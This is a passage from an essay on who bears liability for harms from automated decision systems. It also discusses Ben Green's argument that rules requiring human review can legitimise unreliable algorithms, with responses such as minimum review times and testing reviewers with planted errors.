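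A low liability cap can still be reasonable, because the vendor may not know whether customers will use its system for birthday messages or mortgage decisions, and it can't control how much time they give their reviewers. Jerry Caviston, who runs the data company Archive360, told ITPro that a provider may share responsibility for a defect, but that a business which gave an agent access to its systems can't simply blame the vendor. A contract could make the vendor pay for faults it knew about and hid, and the buyer pay for unsafe deployment.

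People who have no contract with a software vendor can sometimes sue it directly. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a California federal judge let a rejected job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against the company that supplied the screening software, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. In a Florida case over a teenager's death, a judge let product liability claims proceed against the maker of an AI companion app, but the parties settled in January 2026 before any appeal. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, property damage and data loss, so it wouldn't help someone whose only harm was being refused a loan because of a faulty score.

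### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring a person to review automated decisions can make matters worse, even though it sounds like a protection. He examined 41 policies. Some forbid fully automated decisions, and others require human discretion or "meaningful" human input. He compared what the policies expect of reviewers with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask.

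He objects that human oversight often fails, and also that requiring it can bring weak systems into use and shift responsibility away from the people who chose them. A government agency might hesitate to buy a system that is too unreliable to run alone. If a rule allows the system as long as an employee reviews its output, the agency can buy it and describe it as safe. When the system makes a harmful error, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer for missing it.

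Green wrote about governments, which can compel people to accept their decisions, but companies face the same temptation. An insurer may find it easier to defend a questionable denial system if a doctor signs the letters. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, suggests that added regulation can reduce a company's control over its AI. In a lending system, for instance, technology staff run the infrastructure, compliance staff interpret the rules, lawyers manage liability and operational managers apply the results. Each new committee or procedure can make supervision more visible while making it harder for anyone to intervene. Frimpong offers no data, so the idea needs testing, but it fits the Pearl Meyer finding that few top executives are sure who decides.

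One reply to Green is that many oversight rules fail because they are vague. A rule can require that reviewers have enough time, know the subject, see evidence the system didn't use and can override the system without a penalty. Arizona's requirement of independent judgement and the EU's requirements for competence and authority are steps towards such a rule. An insurer that gave its doctors 1.2 seconds per claim would fail a rule that set a realistic minimum review time.

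Minimum review times are easy to evade, however. A reviewer can leave a file open for five minutes while doing something else, and even an attentive expert may miss errors that are rare or leave no trace in the file. More detailed rules would therefore address the worst cases of rushed approval but not fully answer Green's objection.

Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the organisation. Before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public should be able to review that justification. For a private insurer, a regulator could do the review, and the insurer could gather the evidence by planting errors in its doctors' files at the workload it intends to set. Suppose the doctors catch 80% of wrong denials at ten minutes a file and 15% at two. The insurer could then use the system at the slower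 pace, or improve it and test again, but it couldn't claim that a two-minute review protects patients. None of the rules in the table requires a company to run this test.
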